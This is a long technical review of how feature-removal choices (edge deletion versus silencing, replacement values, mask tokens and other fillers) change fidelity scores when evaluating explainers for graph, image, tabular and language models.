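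The gap between the two averages, 6 − 2 = 4, comes entirely from the message that nobody removed: its weight differs by 2/3, and 2/3 × 6 = 4. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the same is true in the first layer of any network that adds up weighted messages. For a node *v*, the gap is

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u} \left[c'_{uv} - c_{uv}\right] m_{uv}$$

where the sum runs over the surviving neighbours *u*, $m_{uv}$ is the message from *u*, and $c_{uv}$ and $c'_{uv}$ are its weights before and after deletion. A large change in the weights doesn't guarantee a large gap. If the surviving messages are 1 and −1 and both weights rise by 2, the changes cancel. An evaluator therefore can't predict how far the scores will differ by counting lost neighbours.

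### When deletion and silencing agree

Deletion and silencing always give the same output if every layer of the network meets two conditions:

- Adding zero messages to those a node receives never changes the result of combining them.
- The weight of each message doesn't depend on which other edges exist.

The network must also make its prediction from the final node states alone. The proof goes layer by layer. Deletion and silencing both leave the input features unchanged, so each node starts in the same state under either operation. If the states agree after some layer, the surviving edges carry the same messages into the next one. Deletion recomputes the weights on those messages, but the weight condition keeps them at their old values. Silencing keeps the old weights and adds some zeros, which don't change the result under the zero condition. The states therefore agree after the next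 layer too, and repeating this argument through the last layer shows that the predictions are the same.

GIN meets both conditions because it adds up the messages, each with a weight of 1. GCN also adds them up, but it divides each message by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, counting each node as its own neighbour. If a node has three neighbours that have no other connections, each neighbour's message has a weight of 1/√(4 × 2), or 0.35. Deleting two of the edges raises the remaining neighbour's weight to 1/√(2 × 2), or 0.50, while silencing them leaves it at 0.35.

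GATv2, a network that learns how much attention each node pays to each neighbour, makes the shares of attention add up to 1. If three messages have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, deleting the edges with 50% and 30% raises the remaining share to 100%. Mean aggregation violates the zero condition, because a zero lowers an average. (One can also write an average of three messages as a sum with weights of 1/3, in which case it violates the weight condition instead.)

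Di Mauro and colleagues checked these predictions on untrained networks by trying every set of removed edges in a small irregular graph. The table shows the largest logit difference between the two operations. A logit is the raw score a network computes for a class before converting scores to probabilities. GraphSAGE is a network that can either add up or average its messages.

| Network | Zeros have no effect | Weights ignore other edges | Largest gap |
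|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, sum | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE, mean | no | yes | 0.410 |

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A layer that multiplies every message by the number of incoming edges and then averages them violates both conditions, but the violations cancel, so the layer computes a plain sum.

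### Two rankings, each scored both ways

Many explainers perturb the network while searching for important edges, so they also have to either delete or silence edges. To see whether this choice interacts with the evaluator's, Di Mauro and colleagues built two versions of Integrated Gradients for edges. This explainer puts a gate on each edge, raises the gate values gradually from 0 to 1, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each gate along the way. The deletion version applies the gate before the network computes degrees or attention, while the silencing version multiplies the finished message by the gate.

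They scored each version's ranking under both operations. For each score, they removed the top-ranked 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of the edges, recorded the fall in the logit of the originally predicted class, and took the area under the curve. A larger area means a higher Fidelity+.

The experiment used nine graph-classification data sets. Five contain real data, four on molecules (BACE, MUTAG, Mutagenicity and Tox21) and one on online discussions (Reddit-Binary). The other four are artificial, including BA-2Motifs and a new task, Synth-Dist, in which each graph contains two houses and the label depends on the distance between them. For each combination of data set and network type, Di Mauro and colleagues trained 40 networks, using ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers. They explained up to 50 test graphs per network.

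GIN served as a control because the operations provably give the same result on it. Across all nine data sets, their logits differed by less than 0.00001, which is rounding error. Of the 13 combinations with GCN or GATv2, two were unusable because the Tox21 networks gave almost every molecule the same class. That left eight with GCN and three with GATv2, and the table shows five of these 11.

| Data set and network | Deletion ranking's lead when scored by deletion | Silencing ranking's lead when scored by silencing | Sum |
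|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

If the scoring operation did not affect the comparison, one ranking's lead would equal the other's deficit, and each row would sum to zero. The sum was clearly positive in 10 of the 11 usable combinations, and in each of those 10, all ten seeds gave the same sign. In nine combinations, each ranking did better under its own operation.

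On Synth-Dist, the silencing ranking had the larger area even when the evaluator deleted edges, though its lead was much smaller under deletion. BA-2Motifs was the only combination without a clear effect on average, but its results varied with network depth. The sum was +0.43 for networks with two layers, −0.18 with three, −0.92 with four and −0.38 with five.

A ranking can be expected to have some advantage under its own removal operation, just as SubgraphX does well on a score close to the one it searches for, but the size of the advantage is more surprising. In the combinations with a clear effect, the lead was between 0.04 and 0.25 in probability, averaged over both rankings and all removal levels. Many gaps between entirely different explainers in the survey by Yuan and colleagues are no larger, even though the two rankings here come from a single explainer with its gate in two places.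 A benchmark that doesn't match the operations may therefore credit an explainer for removing edges the same way the evaluator does.

### A weaker result for GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer's learned mask can also act either before or after the network computes degrees and attention. Di Mauro and colleagues tried both versions on the same 11 combinations. Each ranking did better under its own operation in only four combinations, all on molecules. On BA-MultiShapes, each did better under the other operation.

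These results are hard to interpret because GNNExplainer's rankings are unstable. When Di Mauro and colleagues restarted it on the same graph, it often produced a quite different ranking. The main runs used 100 rounds of optimisation, but in a pilot the rankings hadn't settled after 1,600. The researchers therefore treat this part as exploratory.

A simpler comparison avoids most of the problem by scoring the same rankings under both operations. Each ranking came from the silencing version, which is the one in standard software. The scores differed clearly in seven of the 11 combinations, with silencing giving the larger area in five and deletion in two. Because the direction varies, an evaluator who switches from deletion to silencing can't correct old scores by adding a constant.

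### Logit, margin and probability

An evaluator also has to decide which output to watch. Fidelity+ normally uses the probability of the predicted class, but Di Mauro and colleagues used its logit as their main measure and reported two others. If $z_k$ is the logit of class *k* and *c* is the predicted class, the three are

$$\text{logit} = z_c \qquad \text{margin} = z_c - \log\sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k} \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

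With two classes the margin is just the difference between their logits.

A change in the predicted class's logit doesn't show how the logits of the other classes changed. Suppose a network gives "mutagenic" a logit of 5 and "harmless" a logit of 2, so the probability of "mutagenic" is 0.95. Removing some edges lowers the logits to 3 and −2. The "mutagenic" logit has fallen by 2, which makes the edges look necessary, but its margin over "harmless" has risen from 3 to 5 and its probability from 0.95 to 0.99.

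For a single graph, the margin and the probability always move in the same direction, because the margin is the log-odds of the probability. Their averages over many graphs can move in opposite directions. A fall in the margin from 10 to 5 lowers the probability by less than 0.01, while a fall from 1 to −1 lowers it by 0.46. Graphs that the network classifies very confidently can therefore dominate the average margin while hardly affecting the average probability.

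The overall counts were similar for logit, margin and probability. The comparison of rankings clearly depended on the scoring operation in 10 combinations by logit, nine by margin and 10 by probability. Each ranking did better under its own operation in nine, eight and nine combinations, respectively. However, the combinations were not always the same across measures. SPMotif, another artificial data set, showed a clear effect only by logit, and BA-2Motifs showed one only by probability. For GNNExplainer's fixed rankings on BA-2Motifs, silencing edges gave the larger area by logit, while deleting them gave the larger area by probability.

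A drop in probability also depends on the network's original confidence. To account for this, Nekka, Seba and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors*, divide both scores by the drop from masking all the evidence. That drop was 0.326 for their detector, which flags suspicious links in a messaging network. Their explainer's Fidelity+ of 0.317 therefore means the probability fell by only about 0.10. Random marking scored 0.228 on the same scale.

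This makes networks easier to compare, but it can't change how explainers rank on any one network, because every score there has the same divisor. Removing part of an input sometimes causes a larger drop than removing all of it, so the divisor isn't guaranteed to be the largest drop the detector can show, although Nekka and colleagues describe it that way.

### One-way and two-way edges

Most graph software stores an undirected edge as two one-way edges so that each end can send messages to the other. Nitrotoluene's ten bonds become 20 one-way edges. An explainer may score the two directions of a bond differently, and an evaluator who ranks them separately may remove only one. A nitrogen atom could then still receive messages from an oxygen atom but no longer send any back. Marking 30% of the one-way edges selects six, which may belong to anywhere from three to six bonds.

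Di Mauro and colleagues ranked the two directions of each edge separately in their main experiment, then repeated the analysis with the directions joined and their scores added. Measured by logit, all 11 combinations now showed the effect, and each ranking did better under its own operation in all 11. BA-2Motifs changed most, from an uncertain −0.263 to a clearly positive 0.332. At least some of the exceptions in the main experiment therefore depended on the evaluator being able to remove one direction of an edge without the other.

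Treating the two directions of a bond as one edge is easier to defend for molecules, because chemists don't think of bonds as having a direction. One-way edges are better suited to graphs whose links have a direction, such as payments.

*FlowX* divides edges more finely still, blocking a one-way edge in a single layer and leaving it working in the others, so a three-layer network offers 60 separate removals for nitrotoluene. This helps when the route of a message matters. In one of the paper's examples, two roads lead into a congested crossing and two lead out. Marking all four as important doesn't show which road in connects to which road out, which someone planning an overpass would need to know. A layer-by-layer explanation is more precise, but its Fidelity+ isn't comparable with that of a whole-edge explanation, because 30% of the layer-by-layer removals can touch nearly every bond.

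### Deleting a node or blanking its features

An evaluator faces the same choice with nodes, and can either delete a node along with its edges or keep it and replace its features, usually with zeros. Yuan and colleagues zeroed the features when they tested SubgraphX. In the first layer, this is close to silencing, because all degrees stay the same and a node whose features are all zero typically sends a zero message. In the second layer, the two methods differ because the zeroed node passes on its neighbours' messages.

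Whether a list of zeros means "nothing here" depends on what the features represent. In BA-2Motifs and BA-Shapes, every node starts with a list of ones, so a node with zeros is unlike any node in the training data. In a molecule, the list often has a single 1 that indicates the element, so all zeros describe an atom of no element. For graphs of words, Yuan and colleagues used features from a language model that represents words as long lists of numbers. The network may well associate a list of zeros with some sentiment, as it could any other list. If a feature is a measurement such as electric charge, zero is an ordinary value. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) lists zeros among the substitutes that add information of their own.

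Deletion avoids inventing features, but it can cut off nodes that the evaluator meant to keep. *GraphSVX* (2021), which computes Shapley values for nodes and features, isolates the nodes it removes. If the only node it keeps is three steps from the node being classified, no message can travel between them, and the distant node seems irrelevant whatever its features. GraphSVX therefore restores one shortest path between the two and gives the nodes along it average features. Similarly, in a Fidelity- test, an explanation that marks an important but distant node fails if the evaluator deletes all the nodes in between, but may pass if the evaluator only blanks their features.

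*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) compares replacing removed atoms' features with averages against deleting the atoms, using 15 molecules of at most 14 atoms. It fits a simpler function to a GNN's outputs for different subsets of atoms, then checks the importance scores derived from that function against exact ones. With average features, the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores (1 is perfect) was 0.9999 for single atoms and 0.991 for pairs. With deletion, it was 0.989 and 0.886, even though the fitted function was larger. According to the paper, this is because deletion changes the routes that messages take, which makes the output vary more sharply as atoms are removed or restored. That is plausible, but the sample is small, and the comparison doesn't show whether the two operations identify the same atoms as important.

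The choice may also affect which explainer scores higher. With blanked features, SubgraphX's Fidelity+ on a set of molecules was nearly three times GNNExplainer's. Di Mauro and colleagues instead deleted edges, the same number for each explainer, and deleting GNNExplainer's edges changed more predictions in seven of the nine combinations they completed. The networks and most of the data also differed, so the removal method may not fully explain the reversal. On the Mutagenicity data with GCN, the share of predictions changed was 7 percentage points higher for GNNExplainer than for SubgraphX, and the probability fell by 0.03 more, but there was no clear difference in how much the logit fell.

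### Choosing an operation

Di Mauro and colleagues don't consider either operation correct in general. Deletion suits questions about the graph, such as whether a bank's model would still flag an account if one of its payments had never happened. Silencing suits questions about the model's computation, such as whether it used the message that this payment carried. Both can also expose the model to unfamiliar cases, since deletion can create impossible molecules and silencing can create combinations of weights and messages that never occurred in training.

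A third option, used by the explainer GraphMask, is to keep every edge but replace unneeded messages with a learned one, *b*. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) introduced GraphMask in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*. They chose this design because they worried that a network trained on nodes with many neighbours might become unstable when most of those neighbours disappear, and that many edges might matter only because they add to the number of neighbours. In the example with three edges, if *b* were 5, replacing the messages 3 and 9 would give (5 + 5 + 6)/3, or about 5.3, which is much closer to the original 6 than the 2 that silencing gives.

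GraphMask trains *b* to replace as many messages as possible without changing the prediction. This is reasonable when searching for edges the network doesn't need. But *b* would be a poor choice for computing Fidelity+, which measures how much the prediction changes when edges are removed, because *b* is trained to keep that change small.

Sometimes the operation changes the size of the scores but not the conclusions. In the GInX-Eval experiments, Amara and colleagues found that strictly removing edges lowered accuracy by about 0.1, while a softer form of selection lowered it by about 0.01, but both led to similar conclusions about the explainers. Since nobody can know in advance whether the conclusions will agree, Di Mauro and colleagues recommend trying both deletion and silencing when the question being asked doesn't determine which to use. They also ask authors to state the operation,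 the output measured, the class it refers to, and whether they removed edges in one direction or both. Many papers use whichever operation their software applies. PyTorch Geometric's fidelity function, for example, silences masked edges.

Their results may not carry over to node classification or to attention networks in general, because all the tasks involve classifying whole graphs and the three GATv2 combinations all involve molecules. They chose the logit as the main measure after discarding an earlier run, but before they looked at the results reported here. A larger area shows only that the output is sensitive to a particular kind of removal, not that the explanation is better.

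The crossed experiment also removed only the top-ranked edges, as in Fidelity+, and never more than half the graph. The ambiguity applies to Fidelity- as well, because keeping an explanation means removing everything else. In the example with three edges, keeping only the edge that carries 6 leaves the average unchanged under deletion but lowers it to 2 under silencing, so the edge looks sufficient only under deletion. At a sparsity of 0.7, Fidelity- removes 70% of the edges, which usually changes the degrees far more than Fidelity+ does. The gap between deletion and silencing could well be larger there, but changes in the surviving messages can cancel, so it would take an experiment to find out.

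## Tests that change the replacement value

Image and table models need a value for every feature, so evaluators must choose a replacement value for any feature they remove. The test measures something slightly different with each common choice.

| Replacement | What it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or black | What the model predicts if these values are zero | Zero may be an ordinary measurement, and black may look like night or shadow |
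| Mean | How much the prediction depends on differences from the average input | No real input may have the average value |
| Blur | Whether the prediction depends on fine detail | Colour and rough shape survive, and may be the evidence |
| Noise | How the model responds to random values here | Noise adds texture and edges of its own |
| Inpainting, where a generative model fills the gap | Whether these pixels add anything that their surroundings don't imply | The generator may paint the evidence back in |
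| Samples from other inputs | What the model predicts, on average, with values from other cases | The combinations may be impossible |
| Deleting words | What the model predicts for the shorter text | Later words change position, and the rest may change meaning |
| Mask token | What the model predicts when a symbol hides the word | The model may never have met the symbol in training |

For example, deleting "not" from "not good" leaves a fluent phrase with the opposite meaning. The prediction then falls partly because the old evidence is gone and partly because the new phrase is evidence against it.

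### Two replacement values, two best explanations

Suppose a model's score is 2*a* + *b*, and the input has *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, so the score is 5. The explanation can mark only one feature. The table compares replacing a feature with zero and replacing it with its average in the data, which is 0 for *a* and 3 for *b*.

| Replacement | Explanation | Fidelity+ (high is good) | Fidelity- (low is good) |
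|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | {*a*} | 2 | 3 |
| Zeros | {*b*} | **3** | **2** |
| Means | {*a*} | **2** | **0** |
| Means | {*b*} | 0 | 2 |

When removed features are replaced with zeros, removing *b* lowers the model's output by 3 and removing *a* lowers it by 2, so *b* is the better explanation. When they are replaced with their means, removing *b* has no effect, because its replacement is also 3, while removing *a* still lowers the output by 2. This makes *a* the better explanation on both Fidelity+ and Fidelity-, and keeping only *a* leaves the output unchanged.

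Both results are correct. Most of the 5 points come from *b*, but an average input gets the same 3 points from *b*. Zeros are the right replacement for finding where the points came from, and means are right for finding why this input scored above average.

In any model that adds up weighted features, removing feature *j* lowers the output by $w_j(x_j - r_j)$, where $w_j$ is its weight, $x_j$ its value and $r_j$ its replacement value. An evaluator who could choose $r_j$ freely could make this drop any size for every feature with a non-zero weight, and so produce any ranking. Convention rules out most of these choices but usually leaves several.

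Because the features don't interact, Fidelity+ and Fidelity- agree on which explanation scores best with either replacement value. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the evaluator chose a suitable value.

### The blind spot

When the replacement values were means, *b* had a Fidelity+ of 0 because masking it left the input unchanged. In any model, if a feature already equals its replacement value, masking it does nothing and adding it to an explanation changes neither score, even if the model relies on it heavily.

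Blacking out pixels can't reveal the importance of pixels that are already black, even if a dark region identifies the object. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out patches of brain scans regardless of what the patches contained. Some were already black, so they counted towards the share removed without changing the scan.

Yes-or-no columns in tables are affected even more. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained models to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies went by air or by surface transport. The data have one column for each of 38 destination countries and five product groups. Every shipment has a 1 for its country and its product group, and a 0 in the other 41 columns. If an evaluator used zeros as the replacement, those 41 columns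 would not change, so none of them could register as important, although a model may well use the fact that a shipment is *not* going to Zambia.

Repeating the test with a second replacement value exposes most cases where masking had no effect because the feature already equaled the first value. Drawing values from other inputs helps less when most inputs share the feature's value. If 90% of them do, nine in ten draws leave the feature unchanged, and the average effect is a tenth of what it would be if every draw changed it.

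### Samples and plausible fillings

A survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, separates three meanings of "absent". Let *A* be the features that the evaluator keeps and $\bar{A}$ the others. Then the model's output for *A* alone can be

$$p_{\text{fixed}}(A) = f(x_A, r_{\bar{A}})$$

$$p_{\text{marginal}}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[f(x_A, x'_{\bar{A}})\right]$$

$$p_{\text{conditional}}(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_A = x_A\right]$$

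The first uses one fixed set of replacement values *r*. The second replaces the removed features with values from other inputs $x'$, regardless of the kept features' values, and averages the results. The third averages only over inputs that match the kept features. The second and third agree in general only if the features are independent.

Averaging over samples gives the same scores as using means for the model 2*a* + *b*, but the scores can differ for nonlinear models. Suppose a model returns $a^2$, the input has *a* = 1, and *a* is −1 or 1 equally often in the data. The mean is 0, so replacing *a* with its mean gives a Fidelity+ of 1. Both −1 and 1 square to 1, so replacing *a* with samples gives a Fidelity+ of 0. The first result shows that the output depends on *a*, and the second shows that no value of *a* in the data would have changed it.

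Conditional filling keeps the inputs realistic, but it can credit features that the model ignores. Suppose the model returns A, which is 1 in half the data and 0 in the rest, and B always equals A. In an input where both are 1, keeping only B means that A is always filled in as 1. The output stays at 1, so {B} has a perfect Fidelity- of 0. Removing A while keeping B also changes nothing, so {A} has a Fidelity+ of 0. With marginal sampling, both figures would be 0.5, which reflects what the model uses.

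Inpainting causes the same problem in photographs. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A correct explanation marks the snow, but when the evaluator removes that region, the generator fills it with snow again to match the rest of the winter scene, so the explanation seems unnecessary. If the evaluator removes the dog instead, the generator may replace it with more snow and strengthen the evidence. In another of the paper's examples, one explainer marked scattered random pixels and another marked a structured region, but their deletion scores were equal because the generator rebuilt almost the same picture in both cases.

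Picard and colleagues conclude that the replacement shouldn't depend on the image. That is right for finding out what the model relies on, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a region adds anything to the rest of the picture still has reason to use inpainting.

### Eleven values for one image network

The main experiment in *Back to the Baseline* changed only the replacement value. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 explainers on ResNet50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet, and computed deletion scores on more than 2,000 images. Their 11 replacement values were:

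- fixed colours: zero, the mean or median colour of the data set, the image's own mean colour, or a random colour
- noise drawn from a uniform or a normal distribution
- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole picture or only locally
- the image with either the strengths or the positions of its wave patterns scrambled, after splitting it into waves of different widths.

The ranking of explainers by deletion changed a great deal from one replacement value to another. The ranking by insertion, computed from 14,000 explanations, was much more stable. Another comparison used nine replacement values and 6,000 explanations on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes images as a grid of patches. Deletion was just as unreliable there, and insertion was less stable than on ResNet50.

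Picard and colleagues favour Fidelity+ over Fidelity-, although these results might seem to suggest the reverse, because insertion, the counterpart of Fidelity-, starts from an image that consists entirely of replacement values. They measured how unusual each altered image was by comparing the network's internal representation of it with that of the nearest training image. By this measure, out-of-distribution images contributed about 80% of the insertion score but about 20% of the deletion score.

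On their account, insertion favours whichever explainer gets the picture out of this unfamiliar region in the fewest steps, and the same explainers tend to do that whichever filling is used. This is a reasonable explanation for the stable ranking, though the measurements don't rule out others. The measurements do show that a stable ranking can depend mostly on how the model reacts to strange images.

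Combining the tests didn't help. Earlier work had proposed subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area to get a ranking of explainers that depends less on the replacement value. This difference is the average of Fidelity+ minus Fidelity- over all sizes. Picard and colleagues computed it for 12 explainers with ten replacement values, and the ranking still changed. They suggest that the earlier study found a stable ranking because it used only replacement values that remove little information.

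### Why zeros and noise favour different explainers

Picard and colleagues also prove that the dependence exists in linear models, where out-of-distribution inputs are not a problem. When the replacement value is zero, removing feature *j* lowers the output by $w_j x_j$, so the deletion curve falls fastest if the evaluator removes features in descending order of $w_j x_j$. Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and the explainer from *RISE* all rank features in that order, so all four are optimal for this replacement value.

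In the second case, the evaluator adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature instead of zeroing it. The average change in the output is then $w_j/2$, which doesn't depend on $x_j$. According to the proof, the optimal explainers are then the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, both of which return the weights $w_j$.

The proof has the order backwards, because noise with a positive average raises the output when a feature has a positive weight. In the model 2*a* + *b*, adding the noise raises the score by an average of 1 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, so Fidelity+ is −1 and −0.5. The deletion curve is therefore lowest if the evaluator starts with the smallest weights, not the largest. The main point is still correct, since the best order depends on $w_j x_j$ with zeros but only on $w_j$ with added noise. An evaluator who recorded the absolute change would get the proof's ranking when all the weights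 are positive.

In a linear model, replacing a feature with noise between 0 and 1 has the same average effect as replacing it with 0.5, which for a pixel is mid-grey. A deep network is not linear, and the graininess of the noise may strongly affect its prediction.

### Removing information without making strange images

Picard and colleagues want a replacement value to remove the information in the marked region while keeping the image an ordinary input for the network. They measured the first by how far the network's logits fell as the replacement covered more of the image, and the second by the distance to the nearest training image. Among the existing values, those that removed more information also produced stranger images.

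The two measurements aren't fully separate. Logits may fall because evidence is gone or because the image is strange, and the second cause would make a trade-off appear even if the replacement removed no more information than other replacements. Picard and colleagues avoided this problem in a further check by giving the network images made up only of the replacement value. For most values, the network predicted a class with confidence, which shows that an image that looks blank to a person can still contain evidence for a trained network.

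They therefore propose to compute a separate replacement image for each network. The method searches for an image that brings every activation in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| f_\ell\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right) \right\|^2$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns a set of waves back into an image. The search changes only the wave positions $\varphi$ and keeps the strengths *r* at the data set's average, which makes the result look more like a natural image. It produces very different images for different networks. The evaluator then pastes parts of the image over the marked pixels.

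The new value removed more information while staying closer to the training images than the existing ones did. That is a better trade-off, but not yet a more accurate ranking of explainers. The method also has some gaps:

- If all activations in that layer are zero, the last layer's fixed offsets still pick a class, so the problem of the default class remains.
- The search makes the whole image empty to the network, but a patch of it pasted beside a dog may not be.
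- The search may stop at an imperfect solution, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge.

### A systematic shift towards one class

Unusual inputs often push predictions towards one particular class, which does more harm than only making them noisier. This effect is called missingness bias. Sridhar and colleagues show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". When they mask patches away from the tumour, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Across the data, masking shifted predictions towards "healthy" even when they spared the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

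They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after masking. If $p_k$ is the share of intact inputs that the model puts in class *k*, and $q_k$ the share of masked inputs, then

$$\text{bias} = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

If a model divides intact scans evenly between "tumor" and "healthy" but puts 80% of masked scans in "healthy", the bias is 0.19. The bias is zero if the shares stay the same, so it misses cases where masking switches equal numbers of scans from each class to the other. Some of the shift may also be correct, because masking sometimes hides the tumor itself.

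Hooker and others had dealt with unfamiliar inputs by retraining the network. Sridhar and colleagues leave the network alone and correct its output. Their method, MCal, takes the logits *z* for a masked input and applies

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where *W* is a table of weights and *b* a list of offsets. They fit these so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the model's original prediction for the intact one. With four classes there are only 20 numbers to fit, and because the fitting problem is convex, no starting point leads to an inferior local solution. They recommend a separate correction for each level of masking, since the bias changes as more features disappear.

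Suppose masking raises the "healthy" logit by 2, and a tumour scan with its background masked has logits of 1 for "tumour" and 2 for "healthy". The probability of "tumour" is then 0.27. Subtracting 2 from the "healthy" logit raises it to 0.73. If the probability was 0.95 for the intact scan, this correction lowers Fidelity- from 0.68 to 0.22 for an explanation that marks the tumour.

Sridhar and colleagues tried the method on medical images, questions and tables, using a vision transformer, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The method often reduced the bias more than retraining or redesigning the model when it used a separate correction for each level of masking, but it usually did worse than retraining when it used one correction for all levels. XGBoost can handle missing values without any replacement, but leaving the values missing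 made the bias worse on two of the three tabular data sets.

Sridhar and colleagues also scored two popular explainers on the brain scans before and after the correction. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on masked copies of one input, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. For both, "sufficiency" (Fidelity-) and "sensitivity" (Fidelity+) fell. The researchers count both drops as improvements because the marked features preserve the prediction better and removing them changes the prediction less.

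The second result counts against the explanations on the usual reading of Fidelity+. It may still fix an error in the original score, if that score partly measured the model's reaction to black patches. But fitting lowers both scores whatever the explainer marks, because it trains the correction to recover the original class from masked inputs. A better Fidelity- after calibration therefore doesn't show by itself that the explanations have improved. Scoring random marks on the corrected model would show how much of the change is unrelated to the explainer.

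### Hiding words from a text classifier

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that the usual complaint about strange inputs is incomplete. For one trained model, replacing some features clearly caused the prediction to fall. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and the fall may not reflect that.

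One example is a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, so the score always depends on the model's prediction for that token. The token never appeared in the training data for this task, so the prediction depends largely on earlier design choices and random initialization.

One study compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, using film reviews and pairs of sentences. For each method, it removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how much accuracy fell, taking a smaller fall as a sign that the altered inputs were less strange to the model. Accuracy fell least with the mask token and with blocking attention, which leaves the word in place but stops the rest of the model from reading it. With BERT on film reviews, setting a word's embedding (the list of numbers that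 represents it) to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token.

The fifth method filled the gaps with plausible words from a language model and averaged over the possibilities. Its accuracy was regularly more than ten points below that of the best method, although its texts should look the most natural. The plausible words can add sentiment of their own, which may explain the lower accuracy. If so, accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unusual an input is.

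Training the classifier on masked text can also change which explainer scores better. On the sentence pairs, Anchors, which searches for words that almost always preserve the prediction, had a lower (better) Fidelity- than LIME, 11.9 points against 20.0. When Hase and colleagues trained the classifier on masked copies as well, LIME did better, with 27.1 against 31.0 for Anchors. The first ranking could still have been right for the first classifier, since the second is a different model. Hase and colleagues instead attribute the first ranking to the unfamiliar inputs, because it is easy to find words that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 when it hasn't been trained on masked text.

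### Current language models

The advice to use a mask token doesn't carry over well to most current language models, which learn by predicting the next word and never see a mask token. BERT saw them throughout its original training. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) compared two versions of Gemma-2b, a small next-word model. One had extra training on film reviews, and the other was a general version trained to follow instructions. They counted a masked review as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original sentences. The ranges cover the three explainers that chose which words to remove. In the last row, they also cover the three models that wrote the new words.

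| Replacement | Trained on reviews | General version |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing words | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Setting attention to zero | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| New words from another model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

The top row shows an extra problem for comparisons, because the same replacement produced out-of-distribution inputs far more often for one explainer than for the other. Erasing the words chosen by a simple gradient method made 19.9% of the reviews out-of-distribution for the general version, but erasing those chosen by KernelSHAP, a common way of computing SHAP, did so for 81.4%.

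Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh prefer to have another language model write new words in the gaps. With this method, the rankings of explainers stayed consistent across three writing models, while the other replacements produced quite different rankings. But they also gave the writing model a target class, so the test measures how easily new words at the marked positions can change the prediction, not what happens when the old evidence is removed.

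Later evaluations still use many different fillers. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces tokens with whitespace, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a padding token, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses an end-of-text token. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention instead, because deleting tokens would shift the positions of those that remain.

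A filler can also change how a model splits its input into tokens. Some DNA models group letters into tokens of varying length. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) warns that replacing one letter with N, the symbol for an unknown letter, changes the number of tokens in these models. Their deletion curves therefore combine the loss of evidence with the effect of the new split, and aren't comparable with the curve of HyenaDNA, whose split stays the same.

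Changing the filler doesn't always change the conclusions. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) introduces a family of explainers for language models and tests them by replacing embeddings with zeros, then repeats the whole benchmark with padding tokens. One of the new explainers had the best average, or tied for it, in all 12 combinations of model and data set. The paper reports that the new explainers kept their ranking against the older ones on LLaMA and Qwen, but doesn't report this for Gemma, the third model family. The paper avoids end-of-text tokens because they can attract disproportionate attention from a model, although Qwen's padding token is also its end-of-text token. Zeros and padding are both unnatural fillers, so their agreement doesn't show how the explainers would rank on natural text.

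Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested eight explainers and a random control on versions of Llama and Mistral. They randomly set word embeddings to zero, with probabilities that depended on each explainer's scores, and matched the average number of words kept. Most explainers beat random scores only when more than half the words remained. Huang and Chan suggest that the models may need a lot of context, or that the explainers may rank their top words in the wrong order. A text with most of its embeddings set to zero is also unlike the text the models were trained on, which may hide real differences between explainers.

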